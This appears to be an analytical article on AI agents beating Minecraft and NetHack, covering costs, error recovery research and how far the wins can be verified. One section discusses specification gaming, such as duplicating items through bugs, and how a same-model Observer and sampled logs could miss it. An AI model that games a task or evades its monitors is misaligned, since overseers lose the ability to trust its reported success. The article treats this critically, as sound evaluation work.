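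To fight the dragon, the agents wrote programs that tracked its behavior. The dragon is always in one of several *phases*, such as circling the island or perching at its center. A human player has to judge the phase by watching, but a program can use Mineflayer to read it from the dragon's internal state. The program can then attack when the dragon perches and move the player away when it takes off, much faster than the model could decide to. On another occasion, the players planned a mass death, which reset the dragon.

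Neither idea deals with the crystals. The dragon has 200 health points, and a crystal within range restores one point every half second. In the average 85-second gap between a player's programs, the dragon could regain 170 points. Four players could cover some of each other's gaps, and the dragon is not always close to a crystal, but the team still had to do a lot of damage quickly, or the dragon would heal.

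About 21 hours into the run, more than seven hours after entering the End, the team found that the crystals were healing the dragon. The players then had to reach the crystals on top of their pillars, and auratian worked out how. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports that the method was to stack dirt. A player jumps, puts a block of dirt under its feet, and repeats this until it can reach the crystal. Dirt is easy to collect, and the climb suits a program because it is one short loop.

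The team still needed about five and a half hours to destroy all ten crystals, and the dragon died 40 minutes later. Under the new plan, the team kept its progress even when its players died, because destroyed crystals stay destroyed, whereas damage to the dragon had kept disappearing.

### Knowing a fact and using it

Most people who have played through Minecraft know that the crystals heal the dragon. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini 4 Argon had learned a lot about the game in training, so it had probably encountered this fact.

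The delay has several possible explanations. The fact may not have come up while the agents were busy with dodging, food and lost equipment. An agent may have thought of it but decided that the pillars were too dangerous to climb. Or an agent may have known it at the start of the fight and lost it in a compaction. The timing of the finding does not show which explanation is right. Google DeepMind could investigate by searching the saved programs and chat for mentions of crystals before hour 21.

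The team's checks were also badly suited to catching this mistake. If a program hits the dragon and confirms that the dragon lost health, it has worked correctly, so the agent has no reason to suspect a failure. But the dragon heals afterward. To notice this, an agent has to compare the dragon's health at the end of one attack with its health at the start of the next, which means checking the plan as well as the program.

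*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, describes a hypothesis that fits this case. It holds that stronger models make fewer errors, but that the remaining errors are deeper and a model reviewing its own work is especially bad at finding them. Attacking the dragon before destroying its crystals is a deep error, unlike a misspelled function name, because every program can work as intended while the plan fails.

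Even when an agent writes a problem down, it may not act on it. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) tested 16 recent models on managing the stock of a simulated store. GPT-6 Astra, which made the most money on average, ran out of broccoli seven days in a row. It recorded the shortage in its notes but kept ordering far less than the suppliers were offering, and it had no broccoli on nine of the next ten days. Astra wrote in its notes that it needed to restock during 26 spells of bad shortages, but it raised its orders after only 3 of them. GPT-6.1 Sol did so after 5 of 24.

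The same pattern appeared when customers reacted to empty shelves by ordering less. In about 21 percent of these runs, the model wrote that the falling orders were connected to its own shortages. It protected the supply of all six customers within three days in fewer than 4 percent. The Argon team did fairly well by comparison, since it changed its plan after finding the cause and kept to the new plan for over five hours.

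### Do models still err more after seeing their own errors?

A context full of failed programs might itself cause more failures. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number. On every turn the researchers name one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. Most of the models they tried were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

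Part of this is ordinary arithmetic. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, its chance of a perfect run falls to s after H steps:

```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 percent, the same chance extends to 693 steps. This calculation leaves out retries, which let the Argon team get much further than its error rate alone would allow.

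But the models also became less accurate from turn to turn, which the formula does not predict. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the history so that some of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest it happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more. Larger models handled long, correct histories much better, but even very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 did worse after seeing errors.

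Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. A model without reasoning also did better when it was shown only the most recent turns. Asking models to check their earlier answers worked less well, because the checks filled up the context and introduced new errors.

Some models from this period still have the problem. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, keep count of records in a ledger. When he added 10 to one of the counts in its history, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 trials. A reminder of the correct count before each message corrected the model's count within two steps. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models tend to repeat a tool call that has just failed. Replacing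 the exact text of the call in the context with a description of the error removed about three quarters of this effect.

The evidence for the strongest models is less direct, but it suggests that seeing an error now helps more than it hurts if the context describes the error truthfully. Pakhomov and colleagues also studied 319 cases in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning task. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over. When a note pointed out the mistake and gave the right value, they got 66 percent of the next few entries right, compared with 51 percent after an uninformative note of the same length. When the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent entering the right value but left the wrong one in place, the share of correct entries fell from 50 to 44 percent.

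Compaction therefore has the same limit as clearing a history of failed repairs. Dropping old turns worked for Sinha and colleagues because a wrong sum affects only the total. But a mistake in Minecraft can leave a player at the bottom of a ravine, so the summary has to record where the player is.

Agents often recover from errors unaided. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors made on websites and in desktop software by agents running models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52 percent, often within a few steps. Recovering from one error also seemed to help with later errors of the same type, although easy tasks could produce the same pattern.

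Long tasks are still hard for models. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on code that simulates events in a 3D world. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (running in the coding tool Claude Code) fell to about a fifth of their short-task scores once a simulation had 13 stages. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, so the harness matters as well as the model. The test does not show how much of the decline comes from earlier errors.

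### How progress builds up over many hours

Few tests last as long as the Minecraft run, but ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) comes close. Its 134 tasks cover science, software, mathematics, office work and games, and each keeps an agent working for at least 12 hours. Human experts need about 57 hours per task on average. The agents can test their work as often as they like, and can also submit it to a separate judge for a score or other feedback.

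Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far followed a smooth curve:

```
S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)
```

Here t is the time spent on the task, S_max is the score the model would eventually approach, t_mid is the time it needs to reach half of S_max, and β sets how steeply the score rises. In a made-up example where t_mid is 3 hours and β is 1, the model would reach 50 percent of S_max after 3 hours, 80 percent after 12 and 90 percent after 27. The curve matched the 12-hour averages almost exactly, with an R² of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit. It also held for smaller sets of tasks that ran for 28 and 72 hours. The researchers could also predict the second half of a 12-hour average from the first six and a half hours.

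Progress was regular only on average. Single tasks had long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and steps backward, as did the Argon run. Fitting this curve to the team's first 13 hours would not have predicted when the agents would discover the healing crystals. Minecraft makes plateaus worse because its steps must be done in order, so a team stuck on the dragon can't make progress on any other part of the task.

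*EdgeBench* also reports that agents did better when they kept working on a task than when they split the same time into separate fresh starts, and that a longer context helped them retain what they had learned. Most of the models had compaction limits of 200,000 or 256,000 tokens, several times the size of an average call in the Argon run. ByteDance Seed estimates that the speed at which the best agents learn during a task has doubled about every three months since September 2025.

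*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which tested 15 leading models on 77 long command-line tasks, found that much of the difficulty lies in staying productive and preserving finished work. The Minecraft team, for example, lost its blaze powder even though it knew how to get it.

### What the run cost

The tokens cost about $520 at Gemini 4 Argon's introductory price, and would cost $1,040 at the standard price. At the introductory price, the team cost $19 an hour, or less than $5 an hour for each player. Each program cost about $0.19 and took 8.6 model calls on average. These figures exclude the cost of the cloud machines and the game server.

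The run used 84 input tokens for every output token, because each call includes the history again. *Caching* reduces the cost of this repetition. The provider stores its processing of a text, and when the next call begins with the same text, it charges less for that part. In the Argon run, 91 percent of the input came from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, a common discount, the input cost about 18 percent of the full price.

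Compaction lowers this bill by shortening every later call, but it also changes the text near the beginning of the context, so the provider has to process the new summary and everything after it once at full price. An agent that compacts too often would lose much of the benefit of caching.

The table divides the $520 among the stages of the run, assuming that the agents spent money at an even rate.

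| Stage | Length | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start to first blaze rods | 4 h 17 min | $82 |
| Blaze rods to first Eyes of Ender | 6 h 26 min | $123 |
| Eyes of Ender to entering the End | 2 h 50 min | $54 |
| Entering the End to finding that crystals heal the dragon | about 7 h 30 min | $142 |
| That finding to the last crystal | about 5 h 30 min | $106 |
| Last crystal to the dragon's death | 40 min | $13 |

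The programs that ended in an error cost about $115 in total, at $0.19 each. The team spent more than that while fighting a dragon that kept healing, even though many of its programs in those hours ran without error.

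## Judging what the run shows

The server's log confirms that the team killed the dragon. At 27 hours and 14 minutes, it records that bulicame "has made the advancement" Free the End, which Minecraft gives a player for killing the Ender Dragon. The server writes these entries itself, so a mistaken announcement like auratian's could not have produced one.

The entry alone does not quite prove the kill, because a server operator can also grant an advancement with a command. But the researchers had disabled cheat commands, and Faldor and colleagues report that no program used a server command. Two other details are consistent with a real kill. The players' programs recorded the dragon's health falling during the last fight, and an image of the End after the win shows a dragon egg on the exit portal, where the game places one after the first kill.

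All of this evidence comes from Google DeepMind. The paper does not announce a release of the programs or logs, so outsiders have to take its account on trust.

### Whether the team won fairly

An agent can meet the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose, which researchers call *specification gaming*. In Minecraft, for example, it might use a bug to duplicate ender pearls instead of hunting for them. The agents had instructions not to exploit such flaws, and Google DeepMind relied on the Observer and its own staff to check that they complied.

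The Observer published a live report with a summary of progress, a log of events it had verified and its findings about the infrastructure. It could also step in if a tool broke or the agents reached a usage quota. It flagged no specification gaming.

The Observer was the same model running in the same software as the players, although Faldor and colleagues call it an independent witness. If the players thought a trick was legitimate, the Observer would probably have agreed. The two false reports of success were a natural test of the Observer, but Faldor and colleagues credit the players with correcting both and do not say whether the Observer noticed either.

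The researchers also read a sample of the logs and found no cases of agents gaming the task. They do not give the size of the sample, so readers cannot tell how likely it was to miss an exploit. Any sample is more likely to miss an exploit used once than one used repeatedly, even if the single use decided the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that the researchers read a random tenth of the programs. They would have a 90 percent chance of missing an exploit that appeared in one program, a 35 percent chance if it appeared in ten, and about a 0.5 percent chance if it appeared in 50.

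Seventeen and a half hours into the run, all four players jumped to their deaths in the End's void within six minutes of each other, so that the game would unload the empty dimension and reset the stuck dragon. A strict judge might question this, though human players also use the void as a quick way home. The reset did not decide the fight, since the dragon survived for almost ten more hours.

### Searches outside the game

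Each agent could search the web from its own machine, outside the game. The programs, the players' chat and the Observer's report contain no trace of a search, but one could have happened without appearing in them.

An agent can look up a Mineflayer function with its search tool, then write a program that needs no network access. It has no particular reason to name the web page in its code or mention it to a teammate. The agents made about 21,000 more model calls than they ran programs, so they had many chances to search. A list of every tool call would show whether they did, but Faldor and colleagues do not report how often web search appears in it.

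Searching would not have broken the rules of survival mode, but it would affect what the run shows, because the agents might have used a guide as well as the model's own knowledge. They probably didn't read a guide to the dragon fight, since almost any would explain the crystals, and the team took more than seven hours to work out what the crystals did. They also didn't know the map in advance, since janesick had to throw Eyes to find the stronghold. Searches about Mineflayer errors would not have left clues like these.

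### How much help the team had

The team had several advantages over a person at a keyboard, most of which Google DeepMind could remove in a later run.

| Advantage | Where it helped most | How to test without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mineflayer reports blocks behind solid rock | Finding ore and the portal room | Have the server hide blocks that a player could not see |
| Mineflayer reports the dragon's internal state | Timing attacks in the End | Remove these values from what a program can read |
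| The pathfinding plugin plans routes | Almost every walk | Leave the plugin out |
| Easy difficulty | Every fight | Play on Normal or Hard |
| The model knew Minecraft and Mineflayer | Planning the game and writing the programs | Change the crafting recipes so that familiar ones fail |

The agents could see through rock, because a Minecraft server sends a bot the contents of the surrounding chunks whether or not anything blocks the view. Many multiplayer servers ban players who use software to do this, because it removes most of the work of mining. It probably saved the agents many hours of digging, but it didn't help them carry blaze powder across the Nether.

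Difficulty mattered most in the End. A direct hit from the dragon's head takes 10 of an unarmored player's 20 health points on Normal and 6 on Easy, so the player can survive one such hit on Normal and three on Easy. Bulicame had 2.5 health points left when the dragon died, so on Normal bulicame might well have died first. That would probably have delayed the win rather than prevented it, because the crystals were gone and the dragon could no longer heal.

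Prior knowledge is the hardest advantage to remove. Faldor and colleagues accept this and describe the run as a test of whether a coding agent can turn what it knows into working programs and teamwork over a day-long task, not of whether it can learn an unfamiliar game. For that narrower question, the model's knowledge of Minecraft is part of the setup, but Mineflayer's special view of the world is still an advantage because it makes the programs easier to write.

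### What one success says about reliability

The win came from a single run, the first the researchers launched. They acknowledge that one run cannot show how reliably the setup succeeds.

Suppose that a team like this one has a probability p of killing the dragon on a new map. If p were only 5 percent, the researchers would still have had a 1 in 20 chance of winning on their first attempt. By the usual statistical standard of 95 percent confidence, one win therefore rules out only success rates below 5 percent. With n wins in a row, the lowest rate that the results do not rule out is the solution of

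```
pⁿ = 0.05
```

| Wins in a row | Lowest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |

Twenty runs would cost about $10,400 at the model's introductory price, and Google DeepMind could do them in parallel. Even five runs would provide far more evidence than one.

The result is stronger evidence because this was the first launch. If the researchers had tried 20 times and reported only a win, a success rate of 5 percent per run would have given them a 64 percent chance of having one to report. There is still selection among projects, because other people were also running agents in Minecraft and a failed attempt is less likely to become a paper.

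One failure did get attention. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got further than any other model there, and then put its most valuable items in a chest. A creeper blew up the chest and the bed where Astra respawned after dying. Astra spent several hours growing potatoes and did not finish the game, although it had five times as long as the Argon team took.

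The Argon team took a similar risk when it stored its first 15 ender pearls in one shared chest. A creeper explosion there could have set the team back by hours, though three or four players can replace lost items faster than one. The run had other close calls, such as when the team recovered all twelve Eyes with two and a half minutes left. A rerun could easily go worse at one of these points. It could also go better, since the team might have finished in under 20 hours if it had looked at the crystals earlier.

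Death never ends a game of Minecraft in normal survival mode, so a team that keeps trying may eventually kill the dragon unless it stops making progress, as Astra did. A useful success rate would therefore be the share of teams that kill the dragon within a set time, such as 48 hours, at a stated difficulty. In the card game Slay the Spire, the leading models win more than 90 percent of games at the easiest setting but at most 20 percent at the hardest, according to *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026). If success rates fell similarly in Minecraft, a result on Easy would be a poor guide to results on Hard.

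*菜就多练？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, also objects that the researchers did not test the agents on enough random maps to show that they can win consistently. It adds that an exact repeat would need the same model, harness and memory system, not just Mineflayer. Nobody appears to have reported a repeat by early December 2026.

### Whether the team was first

Faldor and colleagues describe the run as, to their knowledge, "the first end-to-end autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents". This claim depends on the conditions listed after it, such as the standard Mineflayer library and the unscouted map, because the Claude Opus 5 agent had already killed the dragon. The conditions follow a comma, so a reader could mistake them for extra detail.

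AltoClef, a much older open-source Minecraft bot written in Java, also has a claim to being first. According to its project description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *altoclef*, it became the first bot to beat the game fully autonomously on May 24, 2021. The evidence is a video linked from that page. Faldor and colleagues do not list AltoClef among their references.

AltoClef runs inside the player's copy of the game and uses Baritone, a program that plans routes and digs or builds as needed. According to its developers, AltoClef can carry out any fairly simple task that it can split into smaller ones, and it can obtain more than 400 kinds of item from a new survival world. But as 爱范儿 points out, it follows task logic that people wrote beforehand. For example, the developers have already specified that a bucket requires three iron ingots and how to get them.

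AltoClef's developers worked out a strategy for beating Minecraft and put it into code, which any number of players can run without a language model. The Argon agents had to work out the strategy and write the code during the game, and they made mistakes that an experienced developer would have fixed in testing. AltoClef is also much faster and has completed the game in less than three hours.

Whether AltoClef counts as an AI agent depends on the definition. Game developers have long called scripted characters "AI", and by that usage the first autonomous win came more than five years before the Argon run. Among agents that use language models, the Claude agent won before the Argon team did. The Argon run is still the first known win in which the agents themselves wrote all the game-specific code above a general Minecraft library, on a map that nobody had scouted. This claim is narrower than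 the headline, but it is the one that matters for judging coding agents.

### Comparisons with human players

Faldor and colleagues cite a median of 45 hours for human players to finish Minecraft's main story, from HowLongToBeat, a website where players report their playing times. They also cite the human speedrun record on a random seed, which is under seven minutes. The Argon team took 27 hours, which is between the two, but neither figure is a good comparison.

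The human median of 45 hours is for people playing in their own way, and many people build houses or explore caves before thinking about the dragon. The agents' only goal was to beat the dragon. There were also four of them, so the run took about 109 player-hours, more than twice the human median.

The Argon team took more than 230 times as long as the speedrun record, which an expert set after long practice, restarting whenever a map looked unpromising. A fairer comparison would be with groups of four people who know the game, play on Easy and try to kill the dragon as soon as they can. Nobody has published such a comparison.

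Joseph Suarez, a reinforcement learning researcher, called the result "1/1000 as impressive" as beating NetHack, an older and much less forgiving game, and said that children beat Minecraft in an afternoon. That is plausible for children who already know the route, but it would not hold for beginners, many of whom have trouble with far simpler tasks, as the tests of SIMA 2 showed.

Suarez's comparison with children also bears on the claim about long tasks. The agents pursued one goal for 27 hours, but an experienced player can complete the same steps in a few hours. The agents took longer partly because they thought slowly, lost their belongings and spent hours attacking a dragon that was healing. The length of the run is therefore a poor measure of how much work they can do. It is better evidence that they can keep pursuing a goal through a long series of failures, which a quick and easy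 win would not have tested.

Faldor and colleagues go further and compare the run with complex software engineering and business tasks, which they say require the same kind of long coding work and coordination. They did not test any such tasks. Failures are also easier to recover from in Minecraft, where a player who dies reappears at their bed, than in many businesses, where a deleted customer database does not restore itself.

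### The NetHack win

NetHack is a game from the 1980s in which the player explores a dungeon drawn in text characters. The player wins by bringing an amulet up from the bottom of the dungeon and offering it to a god, which players call an *ascension*. If the character dies, the player has to start again in a new dungeon.

A language model also won NetHack about a month before Google DeepMind's paper. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won on September 21, 2026, after 37,140 turns. Kenny believes it was the first recorded win by an agent using a language model. The agent played on Hardfought, a public server, and anyone can read the server's record of the game, so in this respect the evidence is better than for the Minecraft win.

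Astra won in a way that resembles the Argon run. In January, Kenny had designed a harness by hand and watched several models struggle with it. For the later attempt, he let Astra build its own harness and didn't write or read the code. This harness presented the game as a terminal with some added structure and let the model send several actions at once. It also included helper code for tedious jobs and kept the agent's memory in files instead of one long conversation. The Argon agents also wrote helpers and notes, though they had instructions to build tools and record lessons.

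Kenny's experience shows that a strong model can now win without a person designing its harness. Both the model and the harness had changed since January, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

Astra had less help with the interface than the Argon team, because it built its own, while the Argon team used Mineflayer, which its developers had spent years on. But NetHack already presents its world as text and waits for the player's next move, which suits a language model. Astra also had access to outside information, including the game's source code, which contains the exact rules for every monster and item. That is a fuller reference than anything the Argon agents are known to have read.

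Astra nearly won on its first attempt and succeeded on its third. If the three attempts were independent and used the same setup, one win in three would rule out only success rates below about 2 percent. Those conditions may not hold, since an agent that builds its own tools can improve them between games.

### Testing Suarez's comparison

Death is permanent in NetHack, which supports Suarez's view that it is much harder than Minecraft. On average, an Argon player died every 10.8 minutes. At a constant rate, its chance of surviving one hour would be about 0.4 percent, so under NetHack's rules all four players would almost certainly have lost on the first day. But some of the deaths were deliberate, and the agents might have been more careful if death had been permanent. Google DeepMind could test this in Minecraft's Hardcore mode, in which a player who dies cannot come back.

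GPT-6 Astra won at NetHack in the same month as the report of its failure in Vals AI's Minecraft test. The setups differed, so this does not prove that Minecraft is harder for Astra, but it is a reason not to rank games for AI by how hard people find them. A child can see a creeper coming and step back, while Argon might still be writing its next program. And a language model may remember more of NetHack's rules than most people who have played it for years.

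Suarez uses the figure of one thousandth to express contempt, not as a measurement. His objection is fair if the question is in which game mistakes have worse consequences. But both wins show that agents can write and repair their own tools over a long task, and his objection is weaker as an argument against that ability.

### Winning NetHack by search

Antithesis, a software-testing company, took a different approach to NetHack. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) reports that the company's system can find a way to win within five minutes on nearly 80 percent of seeds. When it succeeds, the median time is under two minutes.

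The company's main product searches for bugs by running a program under many conditions. It runs the program on a *deterministic* virtual machine, where the same inputs always produce the same result, so the search can return to an earlier state and try something else. A person or an AI agent describes part of a strategy, and the system searches for moves that make it work. If the character dies in one copy of the game, another copy can continue from before the mistake.

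This helps a great deal and makes the result hard to compare with Astra's. Astra played on a public server and could not undo its moves, while Antithesis's system can discard its failures and keep the winning path. The Argon team was in between, since its players came back after dying but could not undo changes to the world. The server restarts were a small exception, but the agents did not choose them.

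Ryan and colleagues describe earlier wins by bots and AI agents, including Astra's, as narrow escapes that depended on lucky seeds and on starting characters suited to beginners. Astra played a Valkyrie, a strong fighter. The same doubt applies to the Argon team, which also had some luck with its map, and only runs on more maps can resolve it.

People wrote programs that could win NetHack, as they did with AltoClef for Minecraft, years before language models did. Ryan and colleagues count two wins by NetHack bots before 2020, including one in 2019 by SWAGGINZZZ, which predicted the game's random numbers and used them to win very quickly. By 2026, a language model could write the winning programs itself.

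| Attempt | What the system could use | What made failure less costly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon team, Minecraft | Mineflayer, route planning, possibly web searches | Players return after death | Won its only reported run |
| GPT-6 Astra, NetHack | A harness it built itself, and the game's source code | New games after each loss | Won on the third attempt |
| Antithesis, NetHack | Partly specified strategies and automated search | The search can go back and try again | Found a win on nearly 80% of seeds |
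| GPT-6 Astra, Portal | The full 3D game, without a walkthrough | The game paused while the model was thinking | Finished in about 24 hours |

Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* describes the pause in the Portal run. This pause spared Astra the time pressure that the Argon agents faced throughout.

Argon and Astra are different companies' models and won very different games, which makes it less likely that the Minecraft result was a fluke of one map or one harness. But both wins are successes that people chose to publish. Of the four results in the table, only Antithesis's includes a success rate over many seeds, and that rate is for a search that can undo its mistakes.
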